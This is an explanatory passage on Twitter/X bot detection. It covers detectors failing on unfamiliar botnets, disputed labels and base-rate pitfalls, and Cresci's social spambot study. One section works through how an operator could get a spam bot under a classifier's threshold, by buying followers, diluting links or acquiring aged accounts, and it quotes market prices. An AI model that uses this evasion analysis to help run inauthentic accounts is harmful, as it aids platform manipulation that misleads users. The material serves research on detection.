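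The experiment has a weakness, because the forests used only four counts and were mediocre even on familiar accounts, as the left-hand column of scores shows. But Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, used more than 1,200 features in a similar test on four datasets, and performance still dropped. Recall fell more than precision. Humans continued to get low scores on every dataset, as they should, but unfamiliar bots often did too.

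Their explanation is that different features expose different kinds of bot. Within Cresci-2017, the most informative feature for simple spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied from tweet to tweet. For social spambots it was the variety in how excited their tweets sounded, and for fake followers it was the following-to-follower ratio. A forest trained to spot one kind is likely to give little weight to the features that expose another.

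### Leaving out a whole botnet

A single dataset can mix several kinds of bot, so leaving out a whole dataset is a coarse test. In *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) instead left out one botnet (a set of bots under one operator) at a time. They gathered about 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups. For human examples, they started with one real user and collected the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those people followed, and so on, assuming that real people rarely follow bots.

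With 30 features and a sample of about 105,000 bots and as many humans, gradient boosting classified 97.8% of the held-out accounts correctly. When the team removed each group from training in turn and tested on that group, the classifier detected an average of only 55% of its bots. The largest groups might have dominated the training, so the team repeated the experiment 100 times with just 500 accounts from each group, and the average was 57.5%.

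They also measured how quickly the detector recovers after training on a few examples of the missing group. The table gives the share of accounts detected in six of the groups.

| Group left out | No examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty Bots: a few links right after sign-up, then silence | 97% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Accounts caught by decoys | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Star Wars bots: quotations from the novels and nothing else | 59% | 99% | 100% |
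| Job-offer spammers | 4% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Scam-link spammers | 2% | 26% | 82% |
| Social spambots promoting an app | 1% | 87% | 98% |

The detector missed 96% of the job-offer spammers, which are crude bots that post job adverts and show no sign of having been disguised. It missed them because its training data contained nothing similar, and adding sixteen examples solved most of the problem. So when a detector misses nearly all of a new group, that alone is not evidence that the group's operator was trying to evade it.

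Two detectors can also have nearly opposite blind spots. Botometer scored 98% of the same job-offer spammers above 0.5, but fewer than 3% of the Bursty Bots, which have no followers and follow nobody. Echeverría and colleagues' classifier caught almost all of the Bursty Bots without being trained on them.

The detector initially missed a fifth of the decoy-caught accounts, and detection barely improved even with 256 labeled examples. In a plot of all the accounts by similarity, the decoy-caught ones overlapped with the human users much more than the Star Wars bots did. This overlap probably explains the small improvement, because more labels help little when the features don't distinguish bots from humans.

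*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, from March 2026, describes poor performance on unseen datasets as a continuing problem for the field. It presents a detector that uses a language model and training designed to ignore the peculiarities of individual datasets. The detector was trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two newer ones, which is a harder and more realistic test than a random split. The paper reports an improvement over earlier detectors.

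### A separate forest for each kind of bot

If each kind of bot needs its own features, one solution is to train a separate forest for each kind. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues did this in the fourth version of Botometer. They trained each specialised forest on one kind of bot, such as fake followers or spammers, and an equal number of humans. They also trained a general forest on all the bots and humans.

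The program then uses the score from whichever forest is most confident. Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.30, the fake-follower forest gives it 0.85, and no other forest goes above 0.40. The general forest's 0.30 counts as a confidence of 0.70 that the account is human. The fake-follower forest's 0.85 is higher, so the account gets a score of 0.85. If the general forest had scored it at 0.10, its confidence would have been 0.90, and the account would have kept the score of 0.10. In the experiments, a final step rescaled the scores. The rule makes it harder for a bot to pass just by resembling most humans in most respects.

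Averaged over six test datasets, recall rose from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%. On a single test set combining these accounts, the gain was much smaller: recall rose from 77% to 86%, precision stayed at 70%, and F1 went from 73% to 77%. The averages give a dataset with 27 bots the same weight as one with 7,102, which probably explains some of the difference. Two of the six datasets also contained bots from the training data, but after the team removed the overlap, the ensemble still did well on both (F1 of 84% and 80%). The researchers warn that results across datasets depend heavily on which ones a study includes, and that it is easy to pick examples that make any method look bad.

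The design also makes it easier to add a new kind of bot, because the developers can train one more forest and leave the rest alone. In a single large forest, a few hundred new examples are outnumbered by more than 67,000 old ones, so they have less influence over the splits. In the team's test with Varol's hand-labelled accounts, the ensemble needed fewer new labels to reach the same F1.

Hays and colleagues dispute the specialised forests' assumption that a dataset of spammers represents spammers in general. They trained small decision trees to guess which dataset a bot came from. For two collections of purchased followers, a single test identified the right dataset 97% of the time. For spammers from seven datasets, the balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The accounts in one dataset tweeted in Italian, and those in another had liked several tweets while other spammers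 had liked none. A "spammer" forest may therefore learn to recognise those particular campaigns and miss spammers from others.

This is a real risk, but the trees don't show how large it is. Italian and English spammers are easy to tell apart by language, but both might still post far more links than people do. Only a test on a new campaign can show whether a specialised forest can recognise it. In the tests above, the ensemble did better than the single forest but scored far below its cross-validation results.

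### The dataset makers reply

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, the team behind Cresci-2017, disputed much of this in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They accuse Hays's team of information leakage, which means giving a model information it would not have in real use. They argue that the "earthquake" tree succeeds only because someone knew how the human accounts had been collected, and that comparing it with a serious detector is unfair.

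That criticism doesn't quite fit what Hays's team did. They gave the tree every word in the tweets, the training program selected "earthquake" by itself, and they looked up the reason afterwards. Any detector that reads the text of those tweets has access to the same word. The small trees can't show that the published detectors relied on such shortcuts. The evidence that they did is indirect and comes from their failures on other datasets.

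Some of the reply's other points are stronger. Hays's team tested only classifiers that learn from labelled accounts and judge each account alone, so their results are weak evidence about methods that look for suspicious similarity across many accounts. The newest of the eleven datasets dates from 2020, and the accounts in it are older than that. Cresci and colleagues also point out that other researchers, including themselves, had already reported that such detectors generalise badly. They largely agree with that conclusion but object to Hays's team presenting it as a discovery.

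A more basic disagreement is whether better data would solve the problem. Hays and colleagues blame simplistic collection and labelling. Cresci and colleagues reply that bots come in botnets, whose accounts share an operator and a purpose and so will always resemble one another, however carefully researchers collect them. A representative sample would have to be drawn at random from all bots, including undiscovered ones. On this view, a detector for retweet bots isn't defective if it misses fake followers, because it wasn't designed to find them.

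On either view, a detector's published accuracy applies to bots like those it was trained on, so anyone choosing a detector needs other evidence that the accounts they want to check are of that kind.

### Old features on newer bots

*On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots* (De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli, 2025; first published in 2021) reports more optimistic results from applying easily obtained features, which had worked on fake followers years earlier, to datasets from 2018 and 2019. One set of features describes the profile, such as its follower counts and whether it has a biography. The other describes the timeline by the share of posts with links, hashtags or mentions and the share that are retweets. The study compared these sets with Botometer's score (version 3) and with the share of posts sent from unofficial apps. The table gives the AUC of a random forest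 trained on each.

| Bots and humans | Botometer's score | Profile | Timeline | Unofficial apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots, celebrities | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Self-declared bots, verified users | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Purchased followers, verified users | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Accounts discussing stocks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Retweet bots, ordinary users | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

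The last two rows are the most interesting because they include bots that work in coordinated groups, and their human accounts don't belong to celebrities. The timeline features do well even on the retweet bots, where Botometer's score is close to useless.

However, the researchers trained a new forest on each collection and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation on the same collection. Botometer couldn't adapt in the same way, because the forest could only learn how to interpret its finished score. The accounts also had to have at least 400 posts, which excluded most of the purchased followers. These results show that simple features can separate these newer bots from these humans once somebody has labelled examples, but not that a detector trained on the old bots would have caught the new ones. Together with the recovery from 16 examples in the LOBO experiment, the study suggests that detectors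 often need fresh labels more urgently than new features.

### Labels that are wrong or out of date

Fresh labels only help if they are correct. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) criticises the labels used to train Botometer. The largest group of "bots" in its 2019 training data consisted of accounts caught by Caverlee's decoys. The researchers who caught them had called them "content polluters" and had not claimed that software ran them. Other accounts were labelled bots for joining "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to build an audience. A detector trained on such examples learns to report spammers and activists as bots.

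Labels can also become wrong over time. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found 332 accounts labeled human that only the new ensemble scored as bots. Three quarters came from Caverlee's data. When the team inspected 50 of them, most no longer fit the label because they had been inactive for years, now posted spam, or were controlled by outside apps. The team left Caverlee's data out of the version it released.

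Botometer's scores also change over time. In April 2018, it gave 47% of the US Congress members on Twitter a score above 0.5, according to Gallwitz and Kreil. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%. They suspect that the developers had added the politicians to the training data as human examples, in which case the improvement is not evidence that the tool became more accurate for other people. Also in May 2019, the tool flagged 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

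Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months. The scores varied enough that an account could be classified as a bot one day and a human another, even with a cautious threshold. The AUC was 0.93 for separating US politicians from mostly English-language bots, but 0.76 for separating German politicians from German bots. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues reply that the study treats every politician's account as human, when media teams often run such accounts with scheduling software. They accept that Botometer mistakes many humans for bots and many bots for humans.

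Different detectors often disagree about which accounts are bots. De Nicola and colleagues describe a study of the 2018 US midterm debate that used three of them, including Botometer. At least one detector flagged about 254,000 accounts, and all three agreed on eight. Some disagreement is reasonable, since one of the three is designed to find accounts that post in sync. But the accounts included in a study can depend on which tool the researcher chooses.

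### What a flag is worth when bots are rare

Even a detector with accurate labels and stable scores can mislead its users when few of the accounts are bots. Suppose a detector has a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 3.4% in every population. The table shows the results of applying it to 10,000 accounts.

| Real share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Share of all accounts flagged |
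|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 3,784 of 4,300 | 194 of 5,700 | 95% | 39.8% |
| 5% | 440 of 500 | 323 of 9,500 | 58% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 88 of 100 | 337 of 9,900 | 21% | 4.2% |

Precision falls from 95% to 58%, although the detector hasn't changed, because there are far more humans to flag by mistake. Training and test sets often contain as many bots as humans, so papers tend to report precision from the high-precision end of this table.

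The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser showed this with real scores. About 40% of the accounts in their data were bots. When they resampled the data so that only 15% were, the AUC stayed at 0.85, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

In practice precision can be much worse. An earlier study had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52%. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, checked every 2,500th by hand, and found that none of these 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, and in their tests a new account with one tweet always got a very high score. Others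 had been inactive for a long time or had shared results from a phone game.

They also checked 121 of the nearly 198,000 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had listed as bots. These included a paediatrician in California, a former director at the World Health Organization and an agricultural newspaper. Five of the 121 were automated, and all five were harmless. Two other teams had checked Botometer's classifications by hand in studies of the Covid pandemic, and only one of the 97 accounts flagged in those samples was automated. Across all four checks, six of the 327 accounts were automated.

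Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate for bots among the parties' followers is zero, and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The first claim goes further than the sample allows. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 3% of all the flagged accounts being bots, which would be more than 7,000. The second claim has a larger problem because they checked only accounts that Botometer had flagged, and a bot that imitates people well would be among the accounts it had passed as human. Checking by eye would probably miss some of those bots too. The checks are strong evidence that Botometer wrongly flags large numbers of people, but weak evidence about how many bots exist.

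### Estimating how many bots there are

Researchers often estimate the share of bots in a debate by counting the accounts that score above a threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Moving the threshold can produce almost any answer. Among the German followers, a threshold of 0.76 classified 52% as bots, and the more usual 0.5 classified 67%. Botometer's alternative score, the "complete automation probability", assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, a figure that came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked manually.

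The objection is right about raw counts, but there is a way out of the circle. If q is the share of accounts flagged, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of bots = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

For the middle row of the table above, this gives (0.0763 − 0.034) ÷ (0.88 − 0.034) = 0.05, which is correct. The formula gives the correct answer at any threshold, as long as r and f are right for that threshold.

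The recall r and false positive rate f usually come from another collection of accounts, which can make the estimated bot share wrong. Suppose 5% of the accounts are bots and the detector's recall is 42%, the average that Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues measured for the older Botometer on unfamiliar datasets. A researcher who assumes 88% recall will calculate a bot share of 2.3%. If recall is 88% as assumed but the actual false positive rate is 10%, the calculation gives 12.4%.

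The researcher therefore has to measure both rates on the accounts under study by labelling a random sample by hand. Cresci and colleagues also recommend manually checking part of any detector's output and repeating the analysis with several thresholds. Labelling enough accounts takes a lot of work when bots are rare. Measuring a false positive rate of 3.4% to within one percentage point requires about 1,300 human accounts. If 5% of accounts are bots, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 bots, which is enough to measure a recall of 88% to within about nine percentage points, provided the labeller recognises all 50.

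## What it costs a bot to change each feature

Bot operators can change many of the things a detector measures. Evasion is the cheapest change to an account that moves its score below the threshold while the account still does its job. If x is the account's current list of features, the operator looks for a new list x′ that minimises

cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) < t and reach(x′) ≥ r,

where t is the threshold and r is the smallest reach that makes the bot worth running. For a spam bot, r might be ten link posts a day. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because the operator could simply stop posting links. The cost covers money, time and any reach the operator gives up. Operators rarely know a classifier's weights, so they guess, or watch which accounts the platform suspends, although programs can also run the search automatically.

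### Getting bot B past the logistic model

B is 200 days old, follows 1,000 accounts and has 50 followers. It posts 40 times a day, and 32 of those posts contain a link. The logistic regression gave it a sum of 3.93, so at a threshold of 0.5 its operator has to bring the sum below 0 to avoid being classified as a bot.

Followers are easy to buy. *Fake engagement* (2026), a price survey of two online shops by the VPN company Surfshark, found that 1,000 fake followers cost $14 to $20 on X, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram. Each change in the table adds to the ones above it.

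| Change | Sum z | Probability of "bot" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0.98 | – |
| 950 more followers | 1.98 | 0.88 | $13 to $19 |
| Links in 20% of posts instead of 80% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 24 of 32 link posts a day |
| An account as old as H's | −1.63 | 0.16 | Moving to another account |

Buying the followers costs as much as a meal. It lowers B's follow ratio from 20 to 1 and removes half of its sum, which would already be enough at a threshold of 0.9. Cutting the links costs the operator more, because B loses three quarters of the posts that earn money. The operator could instead keep all 32 link posts and dilute them with 128 harmless ones, but B would then post 160 times a day. The higher posting rate would cancel half of the gain, leaving B's probability at 0.80 instead of 0.69.

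Age is different because the operator can't edit it. B would need six years to become as old as H, so in practice the operator has to get hold of an old account.

The operator doesn't need all three steps. An account as old as H's with 1,000 followers scores 0.39 even if 80% of its posts contain links, so the operator didn't need to cut link posts. Adding followers alone would also work, but B would need about 21,000, at a cost of roughly $290 to $420. Alternatively, after the first two changes, B could drop to six posts a day and score just under 0.5. At a link share of 20%, that leaves about one link post a day, far short of the ten in the example.

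An old account that has never posted is even better for the operator, because a month of heavy posting barely raises its lifetime posting rate. Suppose the operator moves B's activity to a 2,400-day-old account with no posts, 50 followers and 1,000 accounts followed. After a month of 40 posts a day, the account scores 0.40 without the operator buying followers or cutting links, and it stays below 0.5 for about three months.

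### The same changes against other classifiers

Like logistic regression, a linear SVM uses a weighted sum, so each change moves the score by a fixed amount. With an RBF kernel, the operator has to make B more similar to the human support vectors than to the bot ones. In the earlier single-feature example, the boundary between the human and the spam bot lay near 18 posts a day, so B would have to cut its posting by more than half. An RBF kernel is also less reliable far from the training data, because an account unlike any of the support vectors has a similarity of almost 0 to all of them, and the model's constant determines its label.

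To evade a k-NN classifier, a bot only needs most of its nearest labelled accounts to be human, so it doesn't have to resemble the average person. If the training data include a small cluster of talkative people who share a lot of links, the operator can make the bot resemble them.

The small neural network from the earlier example is easier to evade than the logistic model. Buying 950 followers lowers B's probability from 0.93 to 0.48, which is below the threshold. Once B has as many followers as accounts it follows, reducing its link share below 50% has no further effect, because the neuron that combines the two features is already at 0.

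Decision trees change their scores in jumps. In the three-leaf tree from the earlier example, B scores 0.89 however many followers it buys, because the tree doesn't use followers. Waiting doesn't lower the score either until B is two years old, because the tree puts every younger account in the same leaf. A two-year-old account with links in 70% of its posts scores 0.04, and B would lose only four link posts a day by cutting its links to that share. A forest averages trees with different cut-offs, which smooths out the jumps, so the operator has to lower B's score on enough of the trees to bring the average down.

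The classifier therefore affects which change is cheapest and how large it must be. But it can't separate two accounts with identical features, so if B copies H's four numbers, every one of these models gives it H's score. The cost of copying the nearest human that the model classifies as human is thus an upper limit on the cost of evasion, whichever classifier the researcher trains. To raise that limit, the researcher needs a feature on which B and H still differ and that is expensive to copy.

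### The spammers that four detectors missed

Yang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure this. They rebuilt four earlier detectors, which used between 6 and 62 features, and tested them with ten-fold cross-validation on 2,060 Twitter spammers, labelled by their malicious links, and 20,000 accounts with no detected malicious posts. Depending on the features and the classifier, the detectors caught between 61% and 78% of the spammers.

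The team then examined the spammers that got through. Their follower counts and following-to-follower ratios were closer to those of the roughly 500,000 accounts in the whole crawl than to those of spammers in general. They also posted much more than other spammers did. The team inferred that spammers were using four tactics:

- getting more followers, by buying them, trading them on exchange sites or creating fake accounts to follow their own
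- posting more, with automatic tools
- mixing harmless posts in with the spam, as one account did by placing a Vince Lombardi quotation between links to scam sites
- rewording the same message, sometimes with "spinning" software that turns one text into hundreds of variants

The tools and the follower shops existed, and the individual cases are convincing. The comparison of missed spammers with ordinary accounts is weaker evidence, because a detector that uses follower counts will tend to miss spammers with normal follower counts, whether or not they bought followers. The team also acknowledges that some of the 2,060 may have been real people's accounts that criminals had hijacked. Such an account has genuine followers and a history of ordinary posts without anyone having tried to evade detection. So the study shows that spammers could evade these features cheaply and that some did, but not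 what share of the missed spammers had changed anything to evade detection.

### Cost minus profit

To rate features, the team defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F),

where C(F) is what a spammer pays to get past the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spam that then goes through. A high value means that evasion doesn't pay. For the following-to-follower ratio, this becomes

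R = (N ÷ T) × (price of a follower) − N × (profit per account followed),

where N is the number of accounts the spammer wants to follow and T is the highest ratio that passes. If T is 1, B needs 1,000 followers in total. The eight shops in the 2013 paper charged between $0.0049 and $0.049 per follower, so at the prices of that time all 1,000 would have cost $4.90 to $49. Evasion pays if following one stranger earns the spammer more than about five cents on average, even at the most expensive shop.

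The formula for link share has the same form. A spammer who wants to post 32 links a day under a limit of 10% has to publish 320 posts a day, 288 of them filler. Software makes filler almost free, so the team rated link share as weak. But the formula treats one feature at a time, so it leaves out the higher posting rate that made dilution a poor strategy for B.

Features of API posts, those sent through unregistered software, are harder to dilute. The bot has to post the filler another way, and the team assumed that this meant typing it on the website. If API posts can make up at most 10% of the total, an account that sends 32 spam posts a day through the API needs 288 website posts a day, or 28,800 a day across 100 accounts. The rating depends on website posts staying hard to produce, so a script that operates a web browser would weaken it.

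The team also applied the formula, or a verbal version of it, to the network features. The average follower count of the accounts a user follows is easy to raise. If B follows 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each, adding one celebrity with 10 million followers lifts the average from 100 to about 10,000. Raising the median takes around 500 popular accounts among the 1,000. Celebrities don't click on spam, so the operator loses about half of the potential victims. A spammer could also improve its clustering coefficient by following groups of people who know one another, but choosing them takes time and leaves fewer targets.

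| Rating | Features | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low (15) | Followers; accounts followed; number of posts; link share; distinct-link share; hashtag share; reply or retweet share; post similarity; duplicate posts; spam words; number of mutual links; average followers and average posts of the accounts followed; following rate; posting rate | The spammer controls the value directly or can buy it cheaply |
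| Medium (6) | Following-to-follower ratio; reputation; share of followed accounts that follow back; API share; link share of API posts; similarity of API posts | Evasion takes purchases, strangers' cooperation or posting by hand |
| High (4) | Account age; betweenness centrality; clustering coefficient; accounts followed divided by their median follower count | The spammer can't edit the value, or has to give up victims to change it |

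The table lists 25 features, although the paper's abstract gives 24 and its introduction splits them 16, 4 and 4. An earlier conference version, *Die Free or Live Hard?* by Yang, Harkreader and Gu, gives 14, 6 and 4. The ratings are also a matter of judgement. The team concludes in its discussion that a spammer can get past the following-to-follower ratio for little money, which fits "low" better than "medium". Nobody had measured what a spammer earns per followed account or per link, so the team assumed that profits were large compared with costs. It described the model as a first attempt and left measuring spammers' income to later work.

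### Do harder features catch more spammers?

The team built a detector from eight older features and ten new ones, including all the network, neighbour and API features in the table except the plain count of mutual links. Comparing it with a detector that uses only the eight older features separates the effect of the new features from that of the classifier. They used a random forest, a single decision tree, a Bayesian network (a model of how the features depend on one another) and Decorate, which combines several varied classifiers.

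| Classifier | Detection rate, older features | Detection rate, all 18 | False positive rate, older features | False positive rate, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 73.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Decision tree | 69.7% | 84.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian network | 76.2% | 83.8% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Decorate | 69.7% | 85.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With all 18 features, the four classifiers' detection rates were within two percentage points of one another, while adding the new features raised the rates by 8 to 16 points. Once the features were fixed, choosing a different classifier made little difference to the detection rate, which agrees with the argument about copying H. The false positive rate was below 1% for the random forest and the single decision tree, but not for Decorate.

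In a second test, the team trained the Bayesian network on these accounts and ran it on 3,500 other randomly chosen accounts. The network flagged 70. The team checked them by hand and found 37 spammers, 25 suspicious advertisers and 8 mistakes. It counted both spammers and advertisers as correct flags and reported a precision of 89%. But ordinary advertisers didn't count as spammers in the training data, and by that rule precision was closer to 53%.

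It is less clear how much of the improvement came from features that are hard to fake. The team ranked the 18 features by the AUC each one reached alone. The top two, the share of distinct links and the link share, were both rated low for robustness. Of the four features rated high, clustering coefficient came 6th, age came 7th, and the other two came 16th and 17th. The team argues that robust features help with the most evasive accounts even when they rank low overall. That is plausible, but the experiment added all ten new features at once, so it didn't isolate the effect of the robust ones.

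Betweenness centrality was also impractical to compute exactly for all of Twitter, so the team suggested estimating it from samples of each account's neighbourhood.

The 85% detection rate was also measured on spammers who had never faced a detector that used the new features. Operators can start adapting to a feature only after a detector begins to use it. The same classifier did badly on a later generation of bots.

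### What followers cost now

Follower prices have hardly changed since April 2013, when Cresci's team paid $13 to $19 for each order of 1,000 followers. After inflation, they have become cheaper.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment that NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence ran between September and November 2025. The Centre bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for posts it had published on seven platforms. Five weeks after the purchase, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts that delivered this engagement, while Instagram had removed 22% and TikTok 4%.

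If B's 950 followers disappeared at X's rate, it would have about 220 left after five weeks and its probability would rise from 0.88 back to 0.95. The operator would have to replace about 780 followers every five weeks, which is still cheap at $11 to $16 but is now a recurring cost. Buying followers also puts the bot itself at risk, since X took down two of the four accounts that the researchers had created to receive the engagement, citing inauthentic behaviour.

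Fake comments cost more than fake likes or reposts. In Surfshark's survey, 1,000 likes cost roughly $10 to $25 and 1,000 reposts on X cost $27, while 1,000 positive comments cost $104 on Instagram and $287 on Facebook. At the Instagram price, buying ten comments on each of 40 posts a day would cost about $42 a day. A feature based on the comments an account receives is therefore harder to fake than its follower count, at least for an operator who buys comments from a shop.

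### What accounts cost now

New accounts are so cheap that losing one matters little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices of 1.3 euro cents for an X account and 0.8 cents for an Instagram account across three markets. Surfshark (2026) put the starting price of a fake account at $0.08 in March 2026. Older accounts and those with more followers cost more, and prices also vary by country.

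Most of the effort in creating an account goes into phone verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, reports an average price of $0.10 to verify one account on X or Instagram in the year to July 2025. The average across platforms varied widely by country, from $0.08 in Russia to $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider succeeded 21% of the time and another more than 90%. On platforms like Facebook, an operator can avoid high prices by registering an account in a cheap country and using it elsewhere.

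The price of account age has changed more since 2013 than that of any other feature. Yang and colleagues rated age high partly because old accounts were expensive, and cited a bid of $1,550 for an account with about 1,390 followers. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account sellers, lists a shop that charges $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. The $1,550 bid and the $20 price aren't directly comparable, because the 2013 account came with a steady following. An "old" account may also be only a few months old, because sellers leave accounts unused for that long to get past filters for new accounts. That is far less than the five and a half years B would need if it had 1,000 followers and kept its current habits.

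Very old accounts are scarcer. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public markets between February and June 2024. On all five platforms they studied, more than 70% of the accounts whose profiles they could inspect were under about three and a half years old. The median asking price for an X account was $17, but that covers listings of all ages and doesn't show what a six-year-old account would sell for.

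If B's operator could find a suitable old account for about $20, the account and 950 followers would together cost less than $40, and the bot could keep all its links. At that price, age no longer deserves a high rating against a detector that uses only the four features. A detector could make a usable old account more expensive by also measuring how long the account was silent before its current activity, which DomainTools recommends as a warning sign. The operator would then need an account with a plausible past as well as an early creation date.

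Accounts with real audiences do cost more. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that new owners repurpose, found 4,641 listings on one market with 823 million subscribers and a combined asking price of $160.4 million. That is about $195 per 1,000 subscribers, compared with $16.52 for fake ones in earlier research. A few absurdly high asking prices inflate the average, and the study could confirm only a small fraction of the sales. But median prices in some categories were also well above the price of fake subscribers.

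Buying an account like this gets around several of the features that are hard to change at once. On a network like X, the account would come with its creation date, its followers and its place among people who know one another, so its clustering coefficient and betweenness centrality would look human on the day of the sale. The 2013 ratings are based on the assumption that a spammer starts with its own account and has to change these values one at a time. The advantage shrinks if the new owner behaves like a spammer, because every stranger the account follows makes its neighbourhood look more random.

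## Bots that went undetected on real platforms

The main evidence that some bot operators try to evade detection comes from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), a study of three groups of Twitter bots that looked like ordinary people. Twitter and a panel of crowd workers missed most of the bots, and automated detectors had mixed results.

### Three groups of social spambots

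One of the runners-up in a mayoral election in Rome hired a marketing firm that promoted the campaign with almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photo, a made-up biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted the post within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with the bots but never got a reply.

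Another 3,457 accounts promoted Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but occasionally one mentioned a specific person and suggested buying the paid version. A further 464 accounts mixed links to Amazon products with ordinary tweets.

The team labelled these accounts by comparing their timelines with one another. It certified 991 accounts as bots, about half of those suspected of retweeting for the candidate. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper, reports that the two annotators agreed closely on the Rome accounts (a kappa of 0.82) but much less on the Amazon accounts (0.35), so the Amazon labels are less certain. The human examples were the 3,474 people in Cresci-2017 who had answered the team's question.

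By the companion paper's totals, the Rome accounts averaged about 4,100 followers each and followed about as many accounts. Their following-to-follower ratio was about 1, compared with 20 for the invented bot B. The ratio was 0.6 for the Amazon accounts and 0.45 for the humans, so this feature was little help in finding either group of bots.

### What Twitter and crowd workers missed

Cresci and colleagues checked which accounts were still live after several years.

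| Group | Still live | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Rome accounts | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts accounts | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon accounts | 99.6% | 0% |
| Malicious-link spammers from the 2013 study | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Purchased followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |
| Scam-link spammers | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Twitter suspended nearly all the scam-link bots but left the social spambots active almost as often as it did human accounts. This is weak evidence that the social spambots were well disguised, because Twitter also left 89% of the 2013 spammers active, and detectors of that period could catch most of them. Twitter may also have cared less about retweets of a politician than about scams.

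The team then paid 247 crowd workers to judge 4,428 accounts one at a time. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority vote decided its label. The workers correctly identified 92% of the humans and 91% of the traditional spambots, which did little except tweet job offers. They correctly identified only 24% of the social spambots. Their accuracy was 8% on the Rome accounts and 51% on the Amazon accounts.

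The gap is so large that the social spambots must have looked much more human than the job-offer bots, though the study's design exaggerates the gap somewhat. To take part, workers had to pass a test that included traditional spambots but no social ones, and they earned only ten cents for every five accounts.

### What the detectors caught

Cresci's team tested several detectors on the Rome and Amazon accounts, each group mixed with human accounts, but not on the Talnts accounts. Recall and the Matthews coefficient are the most useful measures here because some of the paper's accuracy and precision figures don't fit the even mix of bots and humans it describes.

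| Method | Rome: recall | Rome: Matthews | Amazon: recall | Amazon: Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Evasion-aware detector from 2013 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Clustering on 126 features | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Clustering on 7 features | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Digital DNA, without labels | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

BotOrNot missed four out of five Rome accounts but caught nearly all the Amazon ones. The Amazon accounts tweeted product links, which are closer to the spam in BotOrNot's training data than retweets of a politician are. BotOrNot's Matthews coefficient for the Amazon accounts is probably too low for a fair comparison with digital DNA. Its other figures are consistent with a test on all 3,474 humans, in which only 12% of the accounts were bots. With equal numbers of bots and humans, the same recall and false positive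 rate would give a coefficient of about 0.88, level with digital DNA's.

Yang, Harkreader and Gu designed the 2013 detector to resist evasion, and it caught about 85% of the spammers in their tests. When Cresci's team rebuilt it and trained it on the original data, it caught 17% of the Rome accounts and 41% of the Amazon accounts. It also flagged about 14% of the humans as bots, compared with around 1% in 2013. Those people had no reason to imitate bots, so something other than evasion must have made the detector worse.

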